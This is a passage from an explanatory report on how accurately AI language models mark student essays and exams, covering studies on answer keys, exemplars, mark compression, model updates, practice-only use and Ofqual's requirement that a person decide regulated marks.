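The correct solution made every model more accurate, but none matched the human markers, who differed from the majority verdict by an average of 5.1 per cent. The false solution made every model much less accurate than having no solution. These errors were largest on questions where the humans had given full marks, averaging from about 29 to 60 per cent depending on the model. A mistake in the teacher's answer key can therefore cause students who solved the problem correctly to lose marks.

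The models were partly following instructions. When the prompt included a solution, it told them to mark by comparison with it and to be strict about what earned credit. It also told them to credit a different method if it was clearly correct, but that doesn't help much when the key has the wrong final answer. A prompt that asked the model to solve the problem first and flag any disagreement with the key might do better, though Yeadon and colleagues did not try one. The answers being marked came from GPT-3.5 instead of students, which may have made them easier to mark than real scripts.

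Even with false solutions, the models tended to give better answers higher marks. Gemini's rank correlation with the human marks fell only from 0.85 without a solution to 0.74 with a false one. A teacher who checked only that the strongest students got the highest marks could easily miss a faulty key. It would be safer to test the tool on a few answers she knows are correct before marking the whole class, and to recheck the key if any lose marks.

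A detailed mark scheme can make AI marking less accurate even when the detail is correct. Yeadon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fine-grained rubrics had this effect on the marking of a thermodynamics exam taken by 252 students.

### Adding sample answers

A marked sample answer shows the tool how the teacher applies the mark scheme. For a ten-mark question, she might add three sample answers to the prompt, with agreed marks of 9, 6 and 3 and a sentence explaining each mark. She would then tell the tool to compare each new answer with all three before choosing a mark. She has to supply the samples again each time she starts a new session.

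Marked samples can be more useful than an elaborate procedure. In *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a marking system for students preparing for the Higher School Certificate, the school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. For each question, the system found the relevant parts of the syllabus, looked up the official meaning of command words such as "explain", and wrote a mark scheme. It then marked the answer one criterion at a time.

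The researchers compared the pipeline with a much simpler method. They gave GPT-5 the syllabus, the command words and five sample questions with their marks, and asked it to mark directly. On 37 questions that a tutor had also marked, the simpler method agreed with the tutor better than the pipeline did, with a weighted kappa of 0.64 and a concordance correlation of 0.81. Concordance correlation works like an ordinary correlation but also falls if one marker is more generous than the other or spreads the marks more widely.

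The samples may have helped by showing how this particular tutor marked, which official documents could not do. The study doesn't isolate their effect, because the direct prompt also contained the syllabus. The tutor marked under time pressure, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the marks contained a few errors.

One of the pipeline's worst disagreements with the tutor came from a single rule. A four-mark question asked students to discuss the consequences of a sustained worsening of Australia's current account deficit. Under the official glossary, students can answer a "discuss" question with points for or against, or both, but the researchers had set the pipeline to require both, a rule they describe as incorrect. The pipeline gave 1 mark to an answer that covered only the harmful consequences, while the tutor gave it 4 and called it a "model response". The pipeline applied the rule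 consistently, so any other student who took the same approach would have lost marks too.

The detailed procedure did seem to improve the explanations. Two other language models compared the pipeline's written justifications with the tutor's, and rated the pipeline's better in 26 of the 37 comparisons and equal in the other 11. But the judges used the state's official marking principles, which the researchers had also built into the pipeline, so the comparison favoured the pipeline.

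### Why exemplars don't settle essay marks

Yeadon and colleagues also tested mark schemes and exemplars on 55 physics scripts, each containing five short essays. The mark scheme listed course content and ideas that students might include. The exemplars were five other scripts, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks. The table shows how the marks changed.

| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation |
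|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| AI, no mark scheme | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| AI with mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| AI with mark scheme and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The mark scheme alone made little difference on average. It reduced GPT-5.2's average error from 11.0 marks to 8.7 but increased Grok's from 9.6 to 14.5. This makes sense, because a list of content doesn't specify how generously to mark. Adding the exemplars reduced every model's error, to between 3.0 and 5.9 marks. By comparison, two human markers typically differed by 6.8 marks.

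Even with exemplars, the models' ranking of the scripts still had almost nothing to do with the ranking from the human marks. A rough calculation from the spread of the human marks suggests that giving every script 66 would have produced an average error of 2 to 3 marks, about the same as the best model's. The exemplars made the errors small by showing the models where marks usually fall.

The poor ranking wasn't entirely due to the models. The five human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between pairs, so there was no stable order for a tool to match. The result might be better on essays that human markers can rank consistently. Still, a small average error doesn't show that a teacher's exemplars have worked. She also needs to check whether the tool puts the essays in roughly the right order.

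EduMark, a tool that Queen Mary University of London built using ChatGPT, slightly over-marked weak students and under-marked strong ones, even though it had exemplars. Its marks for middling work were close to the educators'. The team ran it alongside the usual human marking on more than 200 lab reports, essays and research posters. In *EduMark AI*, the project's leader, Deepshikha, recommends putting two or three examples each of excellent, good and poor work in the prompt.

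Deepshikha suggests that the tool rewarded weak work for using the right terminology or having part of the right structure, and missed originality and subtle reasoning in strong work. Corsi and colleagues found the same compression. The EduMark team did not report running the tool without exemplars, so their effect on this problem is unknown. The tool's marks mostly differed from educators' marks by 10 per cent or less, but a 10 per cent difference could be a whole degree class.

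Adding very strong and very weak samples may not fix compression. The physics exemplars included both, and the models' marks were still less spread out than the humans'.

### Choosing the samples

A model may copy features of an example that the teacher never meant as part of the standard. The developers of the English trial tool saw this when they added sample multiple-choice questions to the prompt for making worksheets. The new worksheets contained only multiple-choice questions, and their average score for variety fell from 54 to 35 out of 100. In marking, if the only high-scoring sample is long and built around one case study, the tool may likewise undervalue a short, excellent answer that takes another approach. Two strong samples that differ in style would make it clearer what earns the mark.

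The marks on the samples also have to be accurate. In the physics study, the human markers agreed so little that the essay at the 95th percentile may have been ranked there largely by luck. Samples like that can still show a model the usual range of marks, but not what makes an essay good. Before using a sample, a teacher could ask a colleague to mark it without seeing her mark, and replace it if the two marks differ by much.

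Samples close to a grade boundary are also worth including, because two similar answers with different marks show the tool where the boundary lies. It could probably tell an excellent essay from a terrible one anyway. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* describes a method that selects samples on this principle.

The teacher should leave the sample answers out of the scripts she uses to test the tool, as Yeadon and colleagues did. If the prompt already contains an essay and its mark, the tool can simply copy that mark, so getting it right doesn't show that the tool can mark new essays.

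## Does a tool tuned on one set of work mark other work correctly?

A tool tuned on one set of work does not reliably mark other work correctly. A teacher who has refined a prompt and tested it on held-out scripts knows how one version of a model marks one assignment by one group of students. If any of these changes, the errors can change too. Compression, the bunching of marks towards the middle, is common across studies, but the studies differ a lot in the size of the errors and in whether the tool is harsh or generous overall.

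### The same models at three universities

In a study from October 2026, Corsi and colleagues tested whether a tool tuned on one set of work marks other work correctly. They used 761 psychology assignments, all of which had counted towards students' degrees. The work came from 125 student volunteers, according to *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the project's first results. Cambridge supplied 133 exam essays, Manchester Metropolitan University 456 pieces of coursework, and the University of Nottingham 172 assignments.

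GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the work in March 2026. Their makers have since replaced all three models. The prompts varied three features with three options each, giving 27 combinations.

| Feature | Least guidance | More guidance | Most guidance or structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark scheme | None | One line on each degree class | The university's full criteria |
| Calibration | None | The expected share of marks in each degree class | The same, plus a warning against bunching marks |
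| Scoring method | Give a mark directly | Judge each criterion, then give a mark | Choose a degree class, then a mark within it |

None of the prompts included sample answers. Each model marked 153 assignments with all 27 prompts, and the researchers kept the prompt with the lowest root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. They used that prompt at all three universities, changing only local details such as the university's name and grade distribution, and measured accuracy on the other 608 assignments. The table shows weighted kappa against the human marks.

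| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Best combination of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.484 | 0.616 |
| Nottingham | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.420 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.282 | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.345 |

A university that chose GPT because it did best at Cambridge could have ended up with the model that had the lowest kappa of the three. Accuracy varied more between universities than between models. When the researchers averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models, the result was in the right degree class for 63 per cent of assignments at Cambridge, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. The average error was 5.2 marks at Cambridge and Nottingham, and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan.

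It isn't clear why the errors were so much larger at Manchester Metropolitan. In May, the University of Cambridge reported that the researchers suspected the range of grades, which was widest at Manchester Metropolitan. If AI tools are least accurate on very weak and very strong work, a university with more of that work will see larger errors. But Corsi and colleagues later calculated that if Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan had the same mix of degree classes, the 3.1-mark gap between them would shrink by only 0.4 marks. Even among work that human markers had placed in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

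The rest of the gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so the study can't separate these causes. If human marking was less consistent at Manchester Metropolitan, the models would look worse there even if they marked just as well.

### Did the best prompt carry over?

The full marking criteria made no measurable difference to Claude or GPT, and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. In the Linux exam described earlier, a rubric improved every model's marking. The type of mark scheme probably explains the difference. Cambridge's summary of its criteria describes a First as showing "excellent range and command of material, original critical analysis", which could apply to an essay in any subject. This result isn't a good reason for a teacher to leave out a mark scheme that lists what a particular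 answer should contain.

Giving the models the expected distribution of grades slightly reduced Claude's and Gemini's average errors, by about half a mark each. In the Nottingham prompt, for example, the distribution for past work was about 9 per cent Firsts, 50 per cent upper seconds, 38 per cent lower seconds and 3 per cent Thirds. The distributions didn't make GPT more accurate. It was already marking too low, and they lowered its marks by a further 0.9 on average.

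The warning about bunching told the models that AI markers tend to squeeze their marks into the middle, and ended with "Use the full range of the marking scale where the evidence warrants it." The warning improved none of the models and made Claude slightly worse, so telling a model about its bias was not enough to remove it.

No prompt was best for all three models. Claude and Gemini both did best without a mark scheme, Claude when it chose a degree class first and Gemini when it judged each criterion separately. GPT's best prompt included the one-line grade descriptions and the warning, although the warning didn't help GPT on average. This result is probably luck, because GPT's typical error was between 8.8 and 9.5 marks whatever the prompt. Gemini's ranged from 8.6 to 11.9, so the choice of prompt matters much more for Gemini users.

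The best prompt also differed between universities. The prompt that worked best for Gemini overall came 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, where the top prompt included the full criteria. A prompt's rank at one university was usually a poor guide to its rank at another. But these comparisons used only 27 assignments from Cambridge, 32 from Nottingham and 87 from Manchester Metropolitan. With so few, chance alone could change the rankings, so it's unclear whether the universities need different prompts.

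### How large is the compression?

All three models compressed the marks at all three universities. The table shows how far the AI marks were from the human marks on average.

| Human mark | AI mark minus human mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

If human markers put two essays 10 marks apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 marks apart. An error of 12 marks can turn a First into a lower second.

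Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI marked perfectly. Human marks contain errors, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely than most to have had a generous marker. A second marker, human or AI, will tend to give it a lower mark, and will tend to give a higher mark to an essay that first got a very low one. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a tool seem to compress marks more than it does.

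*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) avoided this problem and found that compression is real but depends on the task. The study used four sets of English-language school essays, each marked independently by two trained people. It sorted the essays by one person's marks and then compared the AI marks with the other person's, so a generous first marker could not create the appearance of compression. All 11 models tested still compressed the marks on two of the sets. There was no compression on another, and the pattern reversed on a set of long stories.

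Corsi and colleagues couldn't run this check because they had only one mark for each assignment. A rough calculation suggests that regression to the mean explains only part of what they found. In the study of human psychology markers described earlier, the lowest correlation between two markers on a compulsory unit was 0.47. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, a 10-mark gap in one marker's marks would predict a 4.7-mark gap in the other's. The models' gap of 2.5 to 3 marks is well below that.

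The same pattern appears in bioscience. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 mark 50 first-year essays against seven criteria, using four ways of prompting. The models tended to give weak essays higher marks than human markers did, and strong essays lower marks. The researchers chose essays to cover a wide range of human marks, which would increase regression to the mean, so the models may compress the range of marks less than these results suggest. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*, one AI mark was 40 marks away from the human one.

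However, Kay and colleagues found that the models generally marked higher than humans, while all three models that Corsi and colleagues tested marked lower on average. A teacher who had read only one of these studies could easily adjust the AI's marks in the wrong direction.

### Can arithmetic correct the marks?

One way to correct a tool that marks 4 points too low on average is to add 4 to every mark. Corsi and colleagues calculated this shift for each model from the 153 assignments and applied it to the other 608. They also tried stretching the marks, moving each one further from the average until the AI marks were as spread out as the human ones.

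| Claude's marks | Average error | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 7.39 | 0.393 |
| With 3.9 marks added | 6.71 | 0.459 |
| Shifted and stretched | 7.58 | 0.491 |

The shift improved both measures. Stretching raised kappa further but made the average error slightly worse than it was with no correction at all.

The five invented essays from the first section help explain this. The human marks ran from 45 to 75 and the AI marks from 56 to 65, so the human marks were about three times as spread out. Moving each AI mark three times as far from the average turns the 56 into about 46 and the 65 into about 74, and cuts the average error from 5.8 marks to 1.7. Stretching the marks works well here because the AI put all five essays in the right order.

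Suppose the same tool marks a sixth essay, which deserves 62, and gives it 65 because the sentences are elegant. The error is only 3 marks, but stretching raises the essay's mark to 74, which is a First and 12 marks too high.

There is a simple formula for the amount of stretching that minimises the squared error:

best multiplier = correlation with human marks × (spread of human marks ÷ spread of AI marks)

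Stretching a tool's marks to match the human spread ignores how well the two sets of marks correlate. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined marks needed stretching by a factor of 1.91 to match the human spread, but their rank correlation with the human marks was only 0.39. If that figure roughly approximates the ordinary correlation, the multiplier that minimises the average error is about 0.7, which would squeeze the marks closer together. When a tool is poor at separating good essays from weak ones, marks near the middle produce smaller errors on average. Stretching makes the marks look more like a human's but adds no information about which students deserve the high ones.

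A teacher doesn't need many scripts to calculate a useful shift. Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The typical error was 191 points without correction. A shift based on ten human-marked essays reduced it to 167, and one based on a hundred reduced it only a little further, to 160.

Even a hundred weren't enough to make pass-or-fail decisions safe. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays. After the shift it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent, so more than a quarter of the results were still wrong. The human marks came from practice websites that don't say who did the marking, so some of these "wrong" results may be human mistakes, but the remaining error is far too large for an exam.

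### Why averaging several models doesn't help much

Averaging several markers' scores reduces error when the markers make different mistakes. If three markers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of their average score would be about 42 per cent smaller than a single marker's.

Corsi and colleagues found that the three models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.90 to 0.93. When three markers' errors all have the same correlation *r*, averaging their marks multiplies the typical error by √((1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3). With *r* at 0.91, that comes to 0.97, a reduction of 3 per cent. The typical error fell by about that much, from 9.5 or 9.6 marks for each model to 9.3 for their average.

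These correlations are partly an artefact, because a mistake by the human marker makes all three models look wrong in the same direction. After allowing for the human mark, the correlations were still 0.74 to 0.78. Some of the remaining correlation could be because the models detected real strengths or weaknesses that the human missed. But the models also all responded to style. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and similar features, together with the university, explained 32 to 37 per cent of the variation in each model's marks, compared with 11 per cent for the human marks. Sentence complexity and readability helped to predict all three models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human ones.

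A teacher who checks ChatGPT's marks by asking Claude may therefore get the same mistake twice. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Disagreement between models is still a good reason to look at a script, since at least one of them must be wrong, but this check misses mistakes the models share. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the same project's May 2026 report, all three models chose the same degree class for 56 per cent of the work, and many of those shared classifications were wrong.

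### What happens when the model changes

Companies replace their models every few months, and a new version can mark much more harshly or generously than the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, using the same instructions.

| Change of model | Change in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
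| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The Sonnet marks went up with one update and down with the next, so a teacher can't assume that newer versions are always stricter. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups, the second group would have seemed about 13 percentage points worse even if both groups wrote equally well. Checking agreement with human marks would also have shown a problem, because kappa fell with that update. A school can't always keep using the old version. Sonnet 4 became unavailable to Sunkavalli partway through the study.

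The 12 models differed widely in harshness, which their correlation with the human marks did not show. The harshest marked 189 points below the human average and the most generous 30 points above it, yet the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all of them.

Evidence on newer models comes from a different task. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and rate each from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share given a 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which was also in the psychology study. There was a similar drop between two versions of Gemini.

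On a smaller set of papers, Guo told both versions of Opus that the conference accepts about 30 per cent of submissions and that they should rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 still rated 92 per cent of the papers on the accept side, while Opus 5.5 rated 12 per cent there. Including an expected grade distribution in a teacher's prompt may also fail to keep standards steady when the model is updated.

The newer models still bunched their scores. Across all 20 models, 473 of 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3, compared with 60 of 72 human reviews. Reviewing research differs from marking undergraduate work, so current models may not compress essay marks as much as the March 2026 ones did. But it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away, or that adding 3.9 marks would work for Opus 5.5 because it worked for Opus 4.6.

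Recalculating the shift after an update fixes only part of the problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested updates to three freely downloadable models that scored research proposals. Adjusting the overall level corrected the average but removed almost none of the disagreement about individual proposals. With one model, Mistral-Small, 93 per cent of the scores were the same number, yet the update changed 59 per cent of the proposals selected for the top 30 per cent. Similarly, a class average could look right again while different students got the high marks.

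### What a teacher should recheck

Corsi and colleagues conclude that accuracy results from one institution don't justify using a tool at another, however careful the original test was. This is right about the size of the errors, which may differ between institutions, but teachers can still learn from studies elsewhere which errors to look for.

A tool tuned on one assignment may not mark another correctly. Even within Manchester Metropolitan, the combined AI marks were on average 6.0 too low for research reports but only 1.4 too low for coursework essays, so a correction based on the essays would leave the reports several marks too low. Prompts can also fail to carry over. At KAUST, Habibullah and colleagues found that the same harsh prompt opening pushed 14 of 17 open models past the limit of acceptable error on one exam but improved seven of them on another. The teacher should mark a sample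 of each new assignment herself before running the tool, then check the tool's average signed error and whether it puts the work in roughly the right order.

Twenty scripts are enough to detect a large bias but not a small one. With a typical error of 9.5 marks, the average signed error from 20 scripts has a standard error of about 2 marks. If the tool seems to be 3 marks too harsh, that could easily be chance, but if it seems to be 8 marks too harsh, that almost certainly isn't.

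A tool's average error can change with a different group of students, even if the assignment and model stay the same. Suppose one class has half its essays in the 50s and half between 60 and 64. With the errors in the compression table, the tool's marks would be 0.6 too high on average, and it would seem to need no correction. If the next class has half its essays between 65 and 69 and half at 70 or above, the same tool's marks would be 7.9 too low on average. The teacher should therefore check the errors separately for weak, middling and strong work, and update any grade distribution in the prompt.

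A new model version takes less work to check, because the teacher can reuse scripts she has already marked, as long as they aren't in the prompt as samples. She runs the old and new versions on them and compares the average marks. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, the smallest of them equivalent to 4.5 marks out of 100. Detecting the Opus change, equivalent to about 2 marks, took around 100 essays. If the old version is no longer available, she can compare the new marks with the ones she saved from it, so it's worth recording the marks, the prompt and the model's full name each time. She should also rerun the scripts at the start of each term, since a company can change a model without telling its users.

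## Is it enough to keep AI marking to practice work?

Keeping AI marking to practice work protects students' grades from the tool's errors, but it doesn't make the tool's comments correct. Because the restriction requires no testing, it appeals to teachers who don't have time to recheck the tool after every new assignment and model update. How much it protects students depends on what they do with the comments and whether the practice marks are used in later decisions.

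### The case for the restriction

The harm from marking errors depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often someone catches the mistake, and how much damage an uncaught mistake does. Keeping AI marking to practice work mainly reduces the damage. If a tool tells a student that a paragraph needs evidence when it already has some, she can reread the paragraph, ask her teacher or ignore the comment. If she wrongly loses eight marks on a final exam, she may never see the marked script, and she could lose a university place before anyone rechecks the mark.

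Comments also matter more than marks on practice work, and there is some evidence that marks can hinder learning. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* cites a 1986 experiment by Butler and Nisan, in which sixth-grade pupils given detailed comments without grades were more motivated and did better than those given grades. It also cites work by Black and Wiliam suggesting that students who get both tend to focus on the grade and ignore the comments. If this holds for AI feedback, a practice tool should give comments and no mark, which would also avoid the bunched and shifting marks described earlier.

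Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports that Jisc's university pilot also favoured formative use. Its initial findings were that AI feedback is most effective in formative assessment, because the mark is the main concern in summative work. This is a reasonable argument about what the tools are suited to, but it doesn't show that students learned more.

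### What the guidance allows

In June 2025, the BBC reported the "low-stakes" limit mentioned earlier, while Tes, a magazine for teachers, referred instead to help with formative assessment. Low-stakes and formative work overlap but aren't the same. A homework mark worth 2 per cent of a course grade is low-stakes but summative, and a mock exam is formative but can have serious consequences.

The Department for Education's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025) says schools can set their own rules on AI, within the law on data protection, child safety and intellectual property. Its newer training materials, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), are more specific and tell staff not to use AI "to make summative judgements or predictions about student attainment or progress".

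The same materials also warn that a language model may give inconsistent feedback, and that using AI to save time on formative tasks "needs careful consideration" because teachers rely on those tasks to plan what to teach next. So the department does not treat practice work as something teachers can leave AI to mark unsupervised.

### Do teachers trust the comments?

In the Washington State pilot, 19 teachers used the platform Colleague AI, and their students submitted 936 pieces of work. Many of the teachers' complaints were about the scores. On one assignment worth 10 points, the tool scored some students out of 10 and others out of 20. It also took off points for things that weren't in the rubric. Teachers were more positive about the comments, which they described as a useful first draft.

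Teachers can prefer the AI's comments to its scores and still find many of the comments poor. Of the teachers who replied to the survey, 57 per cent said the feedback was clear and actionable, 24 per cent said it was vague or unhelpful, and 18 per cent said it was incorrect or misleading. Only 13 teachers replied, so 18 per cent is about two people. All 13 had volunteered, which probably made them more open to AI than most teachers. The figures also measure only opinion, since nobody independently checked the comments.

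Teachers at a secondary school in Norway were similarly divided. Twenty-one of them used Learny in early 2025, a tool that drafts comments for the teacher to edit and can also send comments directly to students. Several said the drafts made the same points they would have made. Others found the drafts too long, too vague or too difficult for students to read. Some worried that such generous praise would lead students to think they had done better than they had. These views come from interviews at a single school, where the tool's maker helped train the staff, and we can't tell from them whether students' work improved.

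### Can students correct a wrong comment?

The argument for the restriction depends on someone correcting the AI's mistakes on practice work. But a student can question a comment only if she suspects it's wrong, and the students who most need feedback are the least able to tell. A student who already understands semicolons will ignore bad advice about them, but one who doesn't may learn the wrong rule and use it in the exam.

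Wrong comments can be common enough for this to matter. The Hong Kong system described earlier gave nine comments per draft, and on average more than one was wrong. If every comment had the same chance of being wrong, about three-quarters of the students would have received at least one wrong comment. A current model may do better.

There is little reason to expect a 14-year-old to spot these errors when even some teachers may struggle to. The Department for Education's toolkit for school leaders notes that trainee and early-career teachers are still developing their subject knowledge and may not yet be able to check AI output effectively.

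Asking the tool again doesn't necessarily help. Teachers using Learny said students could request feedback repeatedly and get different comments on work they hadn't changed. One teacher described high-achieving students who kept asking because the tool always found something else to improve. Another wanted to allow students only two or three requests, and only after they had worked on a task for at least an hour.

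Students also have to act on the feedback. In the Washington pilot, an average of only 8.7 per cent submitted their work more than once, though two-thirds did in one classroom. Teachers could limit students to one submission, and some students may have used the advice in their next assignment, so the low average doesn't mean that the rest ignored the comments. But the main reason to think marking errors on drafts are harmless is that students can correct the draft, and in most of these classrooms few students did so or were able to.

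A teacher can build the checking into the lesson instead. Jeffrey's *Draft–redraft–reframe* describes this approach with 86 students at a selective school in Brunei. They wrote a paragraph in class and pasted it into ChatGPT with a prompt from their teacher. The tool explained the three most serious mechanical errors, suggested two larger improvements and rewrote the paragraph. Students highlighted each error in red and its correction in green, decided which of the larger suggestions to accept, and gave a final draft to the teacher.

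Of the 67 students who completed a survey, 85 per cent found the feedback very or enormously helpful, but only 28 per cent said it helped them to identify strengths. Jeffrey reports that the final drafts improved. However, there was no comparison group, and the students had a corrected version in front of them while they revised, so the improvement doesn't show that they could write a better paragraph without help.

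### When the practice mark is wrong

A mark on practice work can do harm even if nobody records it. If the tool compresses marks towards the middle, a student who writes First-class essays may see practice marks in the low 60s all year and decide that a First is out of reach. A student whose essays deserve 45 but get 56 has less reason to ask for help. These effects are predictions, because Corsi and colleagues measured marks and not students' reactions, but the direction of the errors makes them plausible.

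Removing the mark solves much of this problem, but overly positive comments can mislead a weak student in the same way.

### Does it matter whether a teacher reads the work?

Many students seem to want their teacher to read what they write, even when it's only practice. For *'They want You to Read Their Work'*, Doyle, Nash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers in England about the trial feedback tool that Faculty built for the Department for Education, and held focus groups with nine students aged 13 to 17. One teacher expected students to stop putting effort into their work if they knew only an AI would mark it. A student said it was demotivating to know "that no one's ever going to check it".

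A science teacher in the Washington pilot asked a class whether AI could grade all their work, and every student said no. They wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, and feared that an AI would just work through a checklist. The teacher, however, thought the AI's feedback was better than the teacher's own. The students did like the idea of using the tool to check their work before handing it in.

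These are mostly predictions about how students would react. The students Doyle and colleagues spoke to had only heard a description of the tool, and four of the teachers had seen it only in a demonstration. In early 2024, the researchers had also deliberately recruited teachers with little experience of AI. In Brunei, where students did use a tool, only 10 per cent felt it reduced their ownership of their writing. But their teacher still read the final draft, and 58 per cent preferred a mix of AI and teacher feedback. Students may readily accept AI comments as long as the comments don't replace the teacher's attention.

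Teachers also learn from reading practice work. Thirty drafts can show a teacher that half the class has misunderstood a topic while there is still time to reteach it before the final exam. Several of the teachers whom Doyle and colleagues interviewed worried that they would lose track of their students' progress if they stopped reading this work. Restricting AI to practice work keeps it away from grades but uses it on the work that teachers learn most from. A teacher could keep some of that knowledge by reading a different handful of drafts in full each time, though she'd miss problems that only one or two students have.

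Practice feedback can also affect a grade indirectly. When Learny sent comments straight to students, their teachers didn't know what feedback they had received. One teacher worried that a student with a bad grade, or the student's parents, could object that the student had followed the feedback. The school could then face a dispute over the grade, even though the tool hadn't marked the graded work.

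### Mock exams

Mock exams are the hardest case for a rule that limits AI marking to practice work. A mock is a practice paper that students take under exam conditions, usually some months before the real one. It doesn't count towards the qualification, so the rule seems to allow AI to mark it. But schools in England may use mock results to predict grades for university applications, put students into sets by attainment, or decide which version of a GCSE paper they will take.

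In GCSE maths, for example, the Foundation paper goes up to grade 5 and the Higher paper up to grade 9. Suppose a school enters students for Higher if they get at least 40 marks out of 80 in the mock. A student's answers deserve 43, but the AI gives her 37, and the school enters her for Foundation. Even if she answers every question correctly in the summer, she can't get more than a 5. The exam won't reveal the marking mistake, because she won't have taken the Higher paper.

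| Use of the mock mark | Possible result if the AI mark is too low | Would the real exam put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning revision | She spends time on topics she already knows | Mostly, if she still does well |
| Predicted grade | A university rejects her application | Often too late for that year's offers |
| Choosing a set | She covers less demanding material | No, because it affects what she learns |
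| Choosing a tier | She can't reach the highest grades | No |

A mark that is too high can also do damage, because a student who takes the Higher paper and falls short of its lowest grade gets no grade.

The department's 2026 wording handles mocks better than a "low-stakes" rule does, because it excludes AI predictions of attainment regardless of what the school calls the work. But according to the same materials, AI "can support and inform your decisions", as long as the decisions remain the teacher's. A teacher could reasonably conclude that she may predict a grade from a mock that AI has marked. If she has no other evidence, that prediction is effectively the AI's.

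The school should therefore decide what the mock is for before students take it. If the marks will affect predictions, sets or tiers, a teacher should mark the scripts. Otherwise, the AI can comment on them, and the school can keep any AI marks out of the records that staff use for those decisions. Rechecking only the scripts near a boundary can miss students whom a large marking error has moved well away from it.

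### What would show that the restriction reduces harm?

The models that Corsi and colleagues tested often chose the wrong degree class, which is good evidence that limiting AI marking to practice work prevents wrong grades if the alternative is to let the AI's marks stand. But a school that allows AI in graded work will usually require a teacher to approve each mark. It is fairer to compare the restriction with that arrangement, and the result depends on how many of the AI's errors teachers catch.

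The projects in Washington, England, Norway and Brunei don't show how keeping AI marking to practice work affects learning, because they didn't compare students at schools with and without this restriction. They also didn't check whether wrong comments led to mistakes in later work.

A trial could randomly assign classes to get practice feedback from their teacher, from AI without marks, or from AI with marks. After a term, every student would write something new without AI, and markers who didn't know which group each student was in would assess it. Researchers could also identify the wrong comments and check whether the students who received them made the same mistakes later. For mock exams, teachers could mark the same scripts without seeing the AI's marks, and researchers could then count how many predicted grades, sets and tiers would have changed.

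In the FeedbackWriter trial, students revised essays they had already written, using comments that teaching assistants had reviewed. The trial therefore doesn't show what students learn from comments that no teacher has checked.

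## Who must award the final mark, and what must that person check?

In England, a person must decide every mark that counts towards a GCSE, an A level or another regulated qualification. If a school marks the work itself, that person must go through all of it and decide the mark, whatever an AI tool has suggested. The rules are much vaguer about what records a teacher should keep of using the tool, although those records can settle a dispute over the mark.

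### Ofqual's rule

In September 2023, Ofqual told every awarding organisation it regulates, including the exam boards, that using AI as the sole marker of students' work broke its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that those rules require human judgement in marking, and that it feared bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. It said it took a precautionary approach partly because of the scale of the system, which issues about 11 million certificates a year.

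The rule rests partly on Ofqual's description of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* by the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications. Software can't meet that definition however accurate it becomes, so AI-only marking would not comply unless Ofqual changed its rules.

Exam boards can still use the rule-based marking systems described in the first section, because Ofqual distinguishes AI from systems that apply a marking grid fixed by human experts. In slides for exams officers, Ofqual (2026) applied the ban to "any component, including non-exam assessment", so a school can't leave coursework to an AI tool even if the coursework makes up only a fifth of the grade.

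Ofqual replaced the 2024 paper on 16 July 2026 with one that puts more weight on innovation and growth. The ban appears to stand, because Ofqual says "our regulatory approach remains the same", as quoted in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children.

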